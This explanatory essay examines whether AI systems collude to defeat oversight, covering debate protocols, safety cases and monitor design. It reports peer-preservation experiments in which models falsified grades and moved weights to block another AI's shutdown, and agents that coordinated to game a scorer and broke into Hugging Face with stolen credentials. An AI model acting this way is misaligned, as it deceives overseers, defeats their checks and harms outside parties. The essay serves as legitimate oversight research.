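Although designers can't choose how much an AI values the universe, they can choose the rewards it gets in training. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed training AIs on a zero-sum game. Two AIs each answer a question, then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. Each AI is trained to maximise its chance of winning. Both may give the same answer, so neither has to defend a falsehood.

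In one of their examples, the question is where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't have to compare every feature of both places, because each debater has a reason to raise the point most damaging to the other. If Alice switches to Hawaii, she loses, because she has admitted that Bali was better than Alaska.

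A mathematical example shows how debate could let a judge check a claim about a million numbers by doing some addition and one test. Suppose Alice gives a false count of the prime numbers below a million. She also has to say how many are in each half of the range. If those two counts add up to her false total, at least one of them must be false, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half in two and gives a count for each part, and so on. After about twenty splits they are arguing over a single number, which the judge can test.

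Irving and colleagues state the general result in terms of computational complexity. A judge whose time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length can directly check answers to problems in the class NP. With perfect debaters, the same judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class a computer can solve with memory limited in the same way but no limit on time. They offered this as an analogy, since real debaters are not perfect and human judges are not algorithms. With human judges, the proposal depends on their claim that in debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

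### The experiment with handwritten digits

They tested the claim on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. The judge was a neural network that had learned to recognise digits from a few randomly chosen bright pixels. Two debaters saw the whole image. One had to argue for the right digit and the other for a wrong one. They took turns revealing bright pixels until the judge had seen four or six. In the main version, the liar had to name its false digit at the start. In a version that was harder for the honest debater, the liar won if the judge chose any wrong digit.

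Table 12. How often the judge reached the right digit

| Pixels revealed | Random pixels, no debate | Debate, any wrong digit counts for the liar | Debate, liar names a digit first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The first and last columns are not quite comparable. Without debate, the judge had to choose among ten digits, but when the liar named one first, the judge only had to choose between two. But the researchers also played out all nine possible lies for each image and counted a win for the liar if any of them worked. The successful lies were mostly claims that a digit was an 8 or a 9. The researchers thought this was because debaters could reveal only bright pixels, so an honest debater couldn't point to a dark place where an 8 would have been bright.

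The result supports the claim that honesty has an advantage when debaters can select evidence but not invent it. It provides little evidence about collusion, because neither debater could have held back to help the other. Both were search programs that tried 10,000 continuations before each move and chose the one most likely to win.

### Collusion in the original proposal

Irving and colleagues discussed collusion mainly as a reason to keep the game zero-sum. They considered rewarding both debaters when both are honest, which sounds less like training AIs to be persuasive. But the judge has no independent way to recognise honesty, so the debaters could collude by telling consistent lies. They also worried that a very capable debater might hack the software that runs the debate so that both debaters won forever. The other debater could win by reporting the hack, but would have less reason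 to do so if it let them both win.

They were less concerned about repeated play. A debater might remember earlier debates and use them to choose its moves, but they thought that in a zero-sum game the best strategy would still be to treat every debate as separate. They even recommended using the same network for both debaters, so that neither would be much stronger. Each could also see the other's internal activity from earlier turns, which would make a deliberate lie easy to detect. Drexler advised almost the reverse, using different systems and restricting what passes between them. Sharing this much is harmless only if the debaters have nothing to gain from a deal with each other.

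### What a zero-sum reward leaves open

A training reward changes a network so that behaviour that scored well becomes more common, but it doesn't determine why the network behaves that way. Throughout training, a debater that cares only about winning could play exactly like one that wants more computing power and wins so that its developers will keep using it. Two debaters of the second kind have a common interest even though their rewards are opposed.

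Suppose the winner of a debate gets 1 point and the loser loses 1. Alice and Bob agree to take turns lying and not to expose each other. Each wins half the time, as two equally good honest debaters would, so they gain nothing from the pact if they care only about points. When it is Bob's turn to lose, he would be 2 points better off exposing Alice, because he would win instead of losing. But suppose both also value every lie the judge accepts, and that after the first betrayal the pact ends and they debate honestly from then on. If d is the chance that each debate is followed by another, the pact is worth keeping when each accepted lie is worth at least (1 − d)(2 + d)/(1 + d) points to each of them.

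Table 13. How much a shared interest must be worth to sustain the pact

| Chance of another debate | Value of each accepted lie |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2 points |
| 50% | 0.83 points |
| 90% | 0.15 points |
| 99% | 0.015 points |

If the shared interest is worth nothing, the pact is not worthwhile however often the debaters meet, which agrees with what Irving and colleagues wrote. But if the same two debaters expect to meet many times, a shared interest worth a small fraction of a win is enough to make the pact worthwhile. Removing the debaters' memory, as Drexler suggested, would reduce the danger of collusion, though perhaps not for copies of one model.

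Using one network for both sides also makes a pact impossible to detect from average scores alone. Every win is matched by a loss, so the network averages zero whether it debates honestly or lets lies pass. Training still works against the pact, because a debater that occasionally exposes a lie wins, and training then makes exposure more common. A pact could last through training only if the debaters almost never broke it, even by accident. The zero-sum reward gives weaker protection after training ends, because nothing then corrects a debater that holds back. davidad's view that two very capable debaters would probably collude is easier to accept for that stage.

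### Prover-estimator debate

Much of the theoretical work since 2018 has dealt with a different weakness, which Beth Barnes described in 2020. A dishonest debater can break an argument into parts so that both debaters know that a part is wrong but neither can tell which. For example, Alice claims that a huge number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. Both debaters can use a quick test to learn that the claim is false, but finding the factors would take far too long. Alice divides the candidates for the smaller factor into four ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Bob knows that one of the four claims is false, but if he has to name it, he will probably choose wrongly and lose.

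*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changed the rules so that Bob only has to give probabilities. He gives each of Alice's four claims a 25% chance of being false. Alice then picks one and says whether his figure is too high or too low. She gains only if she is right, and since she can't find the factor either, she gains very little. If she divides that claim's range into four again, Bob's figure for each part falls to about 6%.

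They proved that an honest Alice can beat any Bob if her argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of its parts have little effect on the conclusion. Suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. The majority would survive even if nearly a sixth of all the studies were worthless, so the conclusion is fairly stable. They also proved that for every dishonest Alice there is a Bob who keeps her average score low without needing vastly more computation than she does. Three of them found an error in the main theorem of an earlier version, and the July 2026 version corrects it with a new definition of stability.

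Bob's work still grows very fast with the number of parts. For q parts, the bound on it is proportional to q × 2^(3q), a factor that is 128 for two parts, about 16,000 for four and about 11 billion for ten. Debaters would therefore have to divide each claim into only a few parts at a time.

These theorems assume a zero-sum game in which both players try to win. They prove that there is a Bob who can stop a dishonest Alice, but not that training will produce him. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that developers can tell whether training has worked from Alice's average score, which will be low if her answers are wrong or her arguments unstable. But a Bob who let her win would raise that score, so the test is reliable only if developers have some other reason to think Bob is trying to win.

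A debater can also win while pursuing a second aim. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, point out that many true arguments may support the same correct verdict, so a debater can choose the ones that also serve its other aim. In their example, a debater that has to show a bridge is unsafe can use evidence that also leads the judge to blame poor maintenance, although nobody asked about the cause. They proved that the effect of a small bias of this kind can grow over many rounds while the debater still wins. An opponent can limit the bias by looking for a consistent pattern across several rounds, but this makes more work for the judge.

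In this model, the opponent is honest and the biased debater works alone. Two debaters with the same second aim would be harder to handle, because the debater who should report the bias would benefit from it. A correct verdict would then not be evidence that the debaters' goals were opposed.

### Does a critic help a weaker judge?

Experiments with language models have mostly tested whether debate makes judges more accurate. They usually compare it with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for an answer and the judge decides whether to believe it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports that, in studies from 2023 and 2024, human and AI judges did better with debate than with consultancy when the consultant had to argue for the wrong answer half the time. This requirement forces the consultant to mislead the judge in those cases, which gives debate an easier standard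 to beat.

Experiments on debate have also had mixed results. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) reports that early experiments on reading comprehension often found no benefit, and that later ones did better after researchers trained or selected more persuasive debaters. It proposes a collaborative alternative to adversarial debate. This may help honest AIs pool what they know, but it can't rely on a conflict of interest to expose dishonest ones.

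*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested debate on 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles, whose answers a computer can check. One model proposed an answer and argued for it. A second instance of that model acted as critic and could agree or disagree. A weaker model then judged whether the answer was right. The paper compared debate with consultancy, in which the proposer defended its own answer, so no model was required to argue for an answer it would otherwise reject. Table 14 gives the change in macro-F1, a score from 0 to 100 that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers.

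Table 14. Effect of adding a critic

| Task | Proposer and critic | Judge | Proposer's solve rate | Judge's solve rate | Change in judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 |
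| Logic | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 |

The two smallest changes could easily be due to chance. With a simpler prompt, the gain in the first row was 7.3 points instead of 14.0. Where the critic helped, judges accepted wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected right answers about as often as before. Elasky and colleagues found that the critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two pairings, the judge mostly summarised the critic's opinion. Rebuttals made no measurable difference, so nearly all the benefit came from a single criticism. Elasky and colleagues warned that five pairings are too few to establish a general rule.

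The proposer and critic in this experiment could both win, so the game was not zero-sum. The critic was an instance of the model it was criticising, yet it found enough errors to help in three pairings, which counts against the idea that copies always approve each other's work. But the models had no evident interest in getting a wrong answer accepted. The experiment measured whether a critic could find and explain errors, but did not test whether it would withhold them if that served its goals.

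Oversight may also become harder as the gap in ability grows. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) compared four kinds of oversight game between weaker and stronger models. Elasky and colleagues report that debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in ability, but success in every game fell as the overseen system became stronger. The debate experiments assumed that both debaters would "faithfully engage in an adversarial debate", and did not address problems with the debaters' incentives.

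### A safety case built on debate

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. By 2025 Google DeepMind had committed to producing safety cases for some future systems, and Anthropic and OpenAI had committed to producing similar documents. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) worked out what a safety case based on debate would need. Most of them worked at the UK government's AI Security Institute. They imagined a slightly superhuman AI that does AI research for its developer inside an offline data centre, where it might sabotage the research by faking results.

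Their argument works only if the debaters reach a state in which neither could do better by changing its strategy. Debaters that collude may never reach it. Training can't reward good counterarguments that a debater never tries, so the debater can keep information from people without losing any reward it has seen, which is called exploration hacking. Buhl and colleagues list several ideas for detecting it, such as training one debater further while the other stays fixed, to see whether it has been missing ways to win. This test would reveal little if the debater continued to hold back, and they admit that nobody yet knows how to get reliable guarantees.

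The judge could also collude. Human time is expensive, so a model that predicts human judgements would decide most of the debates. Buhl and colleagues note that this model might deliberately misrepresent what people think, "perhaps in collusion with the system we are training". A zero-sum reward doesn't prevent this if the judge and both debaters aim for the same verdict. They propose tests to show that the judge isn't capable of this kind of deception, but they don't know whether a judge good enough for the job would pass.

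Buhl and colleagues also consider coordination between copies at different times. In their design, sabotage takes many bad actions, and developers reset the data centre after each job. Suppose sabotage takes ten bad actions, and an AI takes 100 actions per job, each with an independent 1% chance of being bad. The chance of ten or more bad actions in one job is about 1 in 13 million. But if copies working on ten successive jobs could all contribute to the same sabotage, they would take 1,000 actions in total, and the chance would be about 54%. Buhl and colleagues note that copies might manage this without communicating, because they are based on the same system.

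Buhl and colleagues concluded that the argument is not strong with current techniques. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises work of this kind for a different reason. In industries such as aviation, engineers use safety cases to find and reduce hazards throughout a system's life, but AI developers tend to use them to justify a system they have already built. This timing matters for collusion, for example, because developers choose between one network and two different ones at the beginning, and a safety case made later can only show that the choice was risky.

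### Monitors and the AIs they watch

AI control is an approach to safety in which developers assume an AI may be hostile and try to limit the harm it can do. They often use AI monitors, which review another AI's actions and report suspect ones to people. The monitor and the monitored AI don't need to be opponents in a game, so any conflict of interest between them has to come from how developers built them. Developers therefore also have to consider whether the monitor might be hostile and whether it would cooperate with the AI it monitors.

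A less capable monitor may be easier to trust because developers may be able to show that it can't scheme, as Buhl and colleagues hoped to do for their judge, but it will also miss more misconduct. Suppose a weak monitor catches 70% of serious misconduct and never colludes, while a monitor as capable as the AI it watches catches 95% if it isn't colluding and none if it is. The capable monitor is better only if the chance of collusion is below about 26%. Developers can measure the two catch rates by planting examples of misconduct, but these tests might not reveal collusion, because a colluding monitor, like a deceptive oracle, might recognise them and behave well. A monitor from another developer might be both capable and independent, though different models can still make the same mistakes.

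### The city of sociopaths

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025, with an online supplement that answers readers' questions. One answer, *What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?*, begins by claiming that AIs smart enough to matter will probably collude. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the situation to a city of sociopaths governed by a few children. The sociopaths start out in rival factions, and the children reward anyone who informs on a plot. Yudkowsky and Soares think this arrangement could last only until the sociopaths were able to seize the treasure the children use for rewards.

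Before that point, the children's method could work quite well. If ten sociopaths plan to steal 100 gold coins and divide them equally, the children can offer 30 coins to the first informer, and every plotter does better by informing. The offer fails once the children can no longer protect the treasure or the informer. This part of the analogy therefore supports Drexler's proposal to have AIs check each other for a limited time and use them to prepare defences.

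Yudkowsky and Soares also respond to the idea that people could use that time to solve the alignment problem. They argue that an aligned superintelligence would end the other AIs' hope of ever controlling the universe's resources. They compare this to asking the sociopaths to complete a ritual that would make the children rulers forever. The sociopaths would look hardest for a way to collude just before completing it. In the example's terms, more than 100 coins would be at stake, and the children couldn't offer the plotters a reward to match what the plotters would lose.

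They also argue that if people can't get one AI to do good work, adding more is unlikely to help, and that a complicated arrangement mainly makes the point of failure harder to see. A monitor has to be clever enough to understand every trick but also "dumb enough" not to be a threat itself. The results in Table 14 are evidence against the claim that adding AIs is unlikely to help when the problem is honest error, since a second instance of the same model sometimes made a weak judge much better. They don't show whether adding AIs helps when the AIs want to deceive people.

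The best reply is that debate can change the AI during training, whereas the children in the analogy can only bribe people whose characters are already fixed. Each lie that an opponent exposes makes the network less likely to tell that kind of lie again. If this happens while the systems are still too weak to coordinate well, they might never become the sociopaths that the analogy assumes. Buhl and colleagues similarly rely on a system that is only slightly superhuman, works offline and continues to train while in use. The reply fails if the debaters learn to hold back before training has changed what they want, and ruling that out requires the exploration guarantees that nobody yet knows how to provide.

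## Do existing AI systems side with each other?

Yudkowsky and Drexler argued about systems that did not yet exist. Researchers can now test how language models behave when asked to set prices, grade other models' work or decide whether another model should be shut down. A result's relevance to the early worry depends on whether the systems were copies of one model, whether anyone told them to cooperate, and whether their behavior harmed people outside a simulation.

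Hammond and colleagues point out that most surveys of AI risk deal with individual systems. Their own classification, written for the Cooperative AI Foundation, covers groups. It separates miscoordination, in which AIs with compatible aims get in each other's way, from conflict, in which AIs with different aims fail to cooperate, and from collusion. It also lists seven factors that make these failures more likely: information asymmetries, network effects, selection pressures, destabilising dynamics, problems of commitment and trust, emergent agency (a group having aims or abilities that no member has alone), and weak security between agents. In July 2026, a group of AIs at OpenAI failed in several of these ways in the same week.

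### Sellers that keep prices high

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had language models set prices in simulated markets with few sellers. In the August 2026 version, they report that the models quickly reached prices and profits above the competitive level without human help, and that they found similar behaviour in auctions.

Earlier pricing programs could do this too. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) compares the experiment with 2020 work by Calvano and colleagues on Q-learning, a method in which a program tries out actions and gradually comes to favour the ones that earn the highest rewards. Those programs learned to charge high prices by playing the same market repeatedly. A language model may not need that practice, because its general training already includes a good deal of economics.

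Fish and colleagues traced part of the behaviour to the models' concern about price wars. Suppose two shops each earn $60 a day at a high price. If one undercuts the other, it earns $100 that day and its rival earns $10. If the rival then cuts its price too, both earn $30 a day. The first shop gains $40 once and then loses $30 a day, so undercutting loses money overall if the price war lasts two days or more. Two models that predict this will both keep their prices high, which is tacit collusion and requires no messages between them.

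Language models acting as sellers can also avoid competing by dividing up a market. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) found this in a Cournot market with several products, where firms decide how much to produce and the total supply sets the price.

A simple example shows why this is profitable. Suppose that two products cost nothing to make, and that the price of each is $100 minus the number of units on sale. If two firms compete in both markets, each makes about 33 units of each product, the price is about $33, and each firm earns about $2,222. If each firm instead makes only one product and leaves the other to its rival, it makes 50 units, the price is $50, and it earns $2,500, or 12.5% more. Customers pay about 50% more per unit and get fewer units.

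Nobody told the models in Fish and colleagues' study to collude, but seemingly harmless changes in the wording of their instructions substantially affected how far prices rose. A regulator who searched the instructions for evidence of a conspiracy might find only an ordinary request to make money.

The simulated pricing experiments show that language models can find and keep to a profitable understanding without talking to each other. They are much weaker evidence about whether a model would do so against its own operator. In a real market, the same behaviour would harm customers, but the companies using the models would get the profits they asked for. If AIs meant to check each other colluded instead, the people who deployed them would lose.

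### Judges that share the author's mistakes

In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Goel and colleagues studied AIs that grade other AIs. They found that the graders give higher scores to models that resemble them, and that different models' mistakes are becoming more alike as the models become more capable.

Measuring resemblance is harder than it sounds, because two very good models agree most of the time simply by being right. Goel and colleagues therefore compared how often two models agree with how often they would agree by chance, given how accurate each is:

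similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose two models each answer 80% of questions correctly, and every question has ten options. If their mistakes are independent, both are right 64% of the time, and they choose the same wrong option about 0.4% of the time, so they should agree on 64.4% of questions. If they actually agree on 78%, their similarity is 0.38, on a scale where 0 means they agree no more than chance predicts and 1 means they always agree. The full measure also accounts for the probability each model gives to every option.

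The researchers calculated these scores from about 8,700 questions in MMLU-Pro, a difficult exam for language models. The graded models ranged from 135 million to 72 billion parameters (the numbers a network learns in training). They came from several developers, so the judges were not just favouring copies of themselves.

A judge may favour a similar model without any loyalty to it, simply because both make the same errors. Knight and Leveson found such shared errors in separately written programs. This bias doesn't depend on the judge knowing whose answer it is reading, so hiding the author's name would not remove it.

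Shared errors also affect which model makes the better judge. Suppose one judge misses 10% of errors on average but 30% of those made by the model it is grading, because the two were trained on similar data. A less capable judge with different training misses 20% of errors, whichever model made them. The second judge is the better choice, although it would do worse on a general test. Differences between models also helped when Goel and colleagues trained strong models on the answers of weaker ones. The strong model's improvement depended heavily on the two models knowing different things.

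A critic that makes similar mistakes can still be useful. In the debate experiments, a second instance of the same model sometimes found enough errors to help a weaker judge. But the trend toward similar mistakes makes it harder to get independent reviewers by buying models from different companies.

### Models that protect other models

*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026), by Yujin Potter and colleagues, tested eight models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model carried out an office task and learned along the way that its work would lead to the shutdown of another AI, which gave it a reason to say something false. All eight sometimes protected the other AI against the user's instructions, at rates of up to 99%.

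*Peer Preservation in LLMs*, a replication posted on LessWrong, describes the six scenarios. In one, the model summarises a company's finances and grades the AI that managed them. The accounts show steady losses, so the rules require a C, which means the AI will be shut down. Some models gave it a higher grade. In another, the model can edit a file that controls whether the shutdown happens. In a third, it has to move recent files off a server that is about to close. The other AI's weights are in an older file that the model should leave behind, but some models moved them anyway.

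"The peer preservation was not mentioned in the prompt at all," Dawn Song, who led the research, told Fortune (2026). But the scenarios described the history between the two AIs. A file or memory gave a trust score out of ten, which was 9.5 for a good partner, 5.2 for a neutral one and 2.1 for a bad one. Models protected good partners most, though they also protected some they recognised as uncooperative.

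Some models objected openly instead. Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were especially likely to refuse the task on the grounds that shutting down the other AI was unethical. Yang tested four models in *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* and also found a range of behaviour, including refusal and full compliance. A refusal can delay a shutdown, but it at least lets people see that the model is unwilling, whereas a false grade hides this.

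The other AI was sometimes presented as a closely related model. *I'm Sorry Hal, I Can't Say That* (Toback, 2026) describes a scenario in which a fictional company tells Gemini 3 Pro to decommission a server, and the AI at risk is called "Gemini Agent 2". That AI existed only as files and records and could not offer anything in return, so a bargain cannot explain why the models protected it.

According to a later article in Fortune (2026), Potter and colleagues thought the cause might be "a general aversion to causing perceived harm to other agents", or something like solidarity among AIs. The replication tested this by replacing the AI with a human employee who would be fired for a low score. Across four models, it found no significant difference in how much they protected AIs and people. This counts against the idea that models regard other AIs as their own side.

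*Peer Preservation in LLMs* confirmed the direction of the original result for most scenarios in five models, but not its size. Rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the original, while Gemini 3 Flash's differed by more than 20. Potter's team then reran Gemini 3 Flash with its original setup and also got different numbers, possibly because Google had changed the model. The replication reports 50 runs for each combination of model, scenario and partner in its text, but 100 in its table of settings. Both studies used a small model, GPT-4.1-mini, to score many of the transcripts. The 99% figure is therefore best treated as an extreme case from one set of conditions.

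More capable models were not consistently more protective. In the Qwen3.5 family, which ranges from 2 billion to 397 billion parameters, smaller models generally protected the other AI more, though the trend was uneven. More reasoning made Gemini 3 Flash more protective but made GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5 less so. In 99% of the cases where Kimi K2.5 broke its instructions, its written reasoning acknowledged the conflict and gave a justification.

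An AI reviewer's kindness towards another AI can undermine a check as much as conspiracy can, but it is easier to design around. A reviewer that only has to say whether a program contains a flaw doesn't need to know how helpful another AI has been, or that a flaw would get that AI shut down. Drexler wanted critics without memory so that they could not trade favours. These experiments suggest a second reason to withhold memory, because a record of past cooperation made the models more lenient even though no trade was possible.

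### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI cooperated on a much larger scale, with consequences outside a simulation. OpenAI was testing their hacking skills on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must break into a program through a specific weakness. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. Some of them found a way to exchange messages, and a group of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

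Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 joined the attack. Over 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began took part.

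METR estimates that about 95% of them were instances of one internal research model and about 5% were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already released to the public. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) also says that the research model was mainly responsible. The incident therefore shows what copies of a model may do together, but it provides little evidence about how models from rival companies would behave.

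ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30–40% of its tasks are impossible to complete in the required way, which they did not intend. Agents given impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and the first message on the main board was a request for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. They soon set up joint projects to fool the program that would score them, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how that program worked.

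No person told the agents to cooperate, but one researcher told METR that they had been trained to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, which could explain some of their enthusiasm. Once on the board, they also received assignments from other agents and may have taken these as instructions. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*, OpenAI found that the behaviour had appeared in its research environment more than two months earlier. OpenAI concluded that the incident was as much a failure of alignment as of security.

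### Did the agents make a deal?

Unlike Yudkowsky's paperclip and staple AIs, the agents on the message board had little to divide, so they had no need to bargain. Each was trying to get a passing score on its own task, and one agent's success did not reduce another's. A trick that worked for one agent could also work for the others.

METR did find a few explicit trades. One agent offered to watch over another's files if the other did the same for it, and the other agreed. But these trades were a very small part of the traffic, and most agents simply posted what they had learned. METR saw no sign of agents holding back and relying on the work of others, the behavior Olson's theory predicts in a large group of selfish people.

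Some agents went further and gave up their own chance of success. Several experiments could crash an agent's run or destroy the program it was supposed to break into, and agents near the end of their budgets volunteered to run them. One agent that still had a very large budget hesitated until others urged it on, then decided that the sacrifice was rational.

Suppose an agent has a 5% chance of passing, and an experiment that ends its run would raise the chances of 400 others by a tenth of a percentage point each. The expected gain is 0.4 passes and the expected loss is 0.05. The agent will volunteer if it values the others' success as much as its own, but not if it cares only about its own score. Shulman expected the members of a superorganism to make this kind of sacrifice. But many of the agents that did volunteer thought they would be disqualified anyway because of how they had seen their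 answer, so they believed they were giving up very little.

METR also had an AI sort the reasons that 100 agents gave for joining the attack during its busiest hour of recruitment.

Table 15. Why 100 agents joined the attack (an agent could have several reasons)

| Reason | Agents |
|---|---|
| To learn about the scoring program or gain access to it | 97 |
| To find solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
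| To obtain shared infrastructure or passwords | 66 |
| To explore an opportunity | 44 |
| Another agent assigned the work | 25 |
| To reset the program they had to break into | 25 |
| To help other agents or return a favour | 21 |

According to the sorting, which METR did not have time to check in detail, most agents joined because they hoped to learn something useful for their own task, and only about a fifth mentioned helping others. This is closer to what Hammond and colleagues call joint misalignment, in which AIs share an aim that their makers don't, than to a pact.

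Being copies probably made cooperation easier. Agents often understood messages that METR thought contained too little information, perhaps because they were the same or similar AIs working on similar tasks. They also came up with the same ideas separately. Two agents invented personal mailboxes about five hours apart, apparently without knowing of each other. Sotala had predicted in 2012 that copies of one mind would rarely misunderstand each other.

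Trust did eventually become a problem on 13 July, when an agent accidentally posted under another's name. Some agents then began to sign their messages cryptographically so that others could check who had sent them. At least 19 agents published keys, and they sent 429 signed messages by the end of the day. A signature proves who sent a message, but not that the sender will keep a promise, which is what the program-reading games were meant to prove. The agents had already cooperated for more than four days without signatures or proof that they would keep their promises.

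### Refusals, quarrels and silence

A few agents objected. One recognised the attack as malicious and did not take part. Another refused to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines but kept using stolen credentials. A third asked the board whether it could email the owner of a private dataset to request access. Another agent vetoed this as social engineering (tricking people into giving access), and the third agent obeyed.

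The veto is a small example of one AI successfully checking another, and both AIs were probably involved in the attack. Objections like this were rare. Many agents noted that the attack was outside their task or questioned whether it was ethical, then carried on. One gave its reasons as "task impossible, peers doing it."

None of the agents told a human. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered doing so. Some thought reporting wasn't their job, and others saw no easy way to do it and didn't look for one. Some reported problems to the message board instead, as if it were the proper authority.

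This is hard to reconcile with the hope that a conspiracy with many members is fragile. If each of 1,200 agents had even a 1% chance of alerting someone, independently of the others, the chance that all of them would stay silent was about 6 in a million. So either each agent's chance of alerting someone was much smaller than 1%, or their decisions were far from independent. Both are likely when the agents are instances of one model in the same situation.

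The one agent that refused to take part made no difference, because the attack didn't need every agent. Drexler lists this among six conditions that affect whether AIs collude. Four others also favored collusion: the agents had similar histories and goals, could all communicate, worked together for days and shared what they knew. Only the large number of participants made collusion harder. The incident is strong evidence that Drexler was right to worry about the other five conditions, but it is no evidence about whether an arrangement that followed his advice would prevent collusion.

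OpenAI also had not asked the agents to monitor each other or offered them any reward for reporting. An agent assigned to monitor others and given a simple way to raise an alarm might have behaved differently.

They also overwrote each other's work, accused one another of recklessness and made confident predictions that turned out to be wrong. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan, heard nothing and went ahead. Hammond and colleagues call such failures miscoordination and conflict. The attack succeeded despite them, so designers can't rely on them to prevent one.

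Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce correct answers to their tasks. Their largest mistake was to conclude from the ExploitGym paper that the scoring program would also inspect how they got those answers. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had not set up any such inspection, so the agents could have submitted their answers and passed. Instead, hundreds of them spent days trying to defeat the inspection they expected. They spread the mistake by talking to each other, because new arrivals read on the board that the scorer was strict.

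### Copies examining copies

METR then had six days to study about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long. It had to give most of the reading to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the incident.

These analysts made errors that METR took some time to notice. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, with a harmless-sounding description. The analyst's account did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. A second analyst, asked to review the case, suggested that the first might have overstated the concern, because the other agents on the board had approved the change.

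METR saw no evidence that either analyst was lying. But it could not rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol had misled it in places, since the same model had cooperated with other agents in activity it knew to be unwanted. METR also could not say how to tell an honest mistake from a deliberate one. The same problem makes it hard to distinguish shared error from collusion in general, and here it affects the best evidence about the incident. For example, METR's claim that agents rarely tried to hide anything from humans rests partly on searches by a model that might have shared the agents' blind spots. Repeating those searches with a model from another company would be a useful test, though Goel and colleagues' results suggest that it would not be fully independent.

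OpenAI's response includes more checks of this general kind. Its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that the safeguards on its public products would have flagged the activity as unsafe. OpenAI also plans to monitor the written reasoning of its research models more closely. That reasoning would have been informative here, because many agents wrote that what they were doing was out of bounds.

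### A shorter route to joint failure

In the early argument, AIs defeat a check by making a deal and trusting each other to keep it. The systems in these studies mostly defeated checks without a deal. A judge that shares an author's false belief approves the error even if it has no motive to do so. A model that inflates a grade to save another AI gets nothing in return. The agents on the message board had nearly the same training, faced nearly the same problem and reached nearly the same conclusion about what to do.

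Yudkowsky's letter is therefore a poor guide to how current AIs fail together, although its warning against relying on having many AIs looks better after July 2026. He expected AIs to cooperate because of their superior reasoning, but much of what researchers have seen comes from common origins and occurs in systems that confuse one another's names. Designers can address common origins by using different data, different developers and different instructions for the checking AI. Reviewers clever enough to make a deal could still make one despite these precautions.

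It is unclear whether the problem will ease or worsen as models become more capable. Models' mistakes have become more alike as they improved, but larger Qwen models were generally less likely to protect another AI. Neither trend is strong evidence of how a superintelligence would behave. A closer test of the early argument would give two separately trained models different goals, a scarce resource to divide and a human overseer to deceive, and measure whether they could agree on a split and keep to it.
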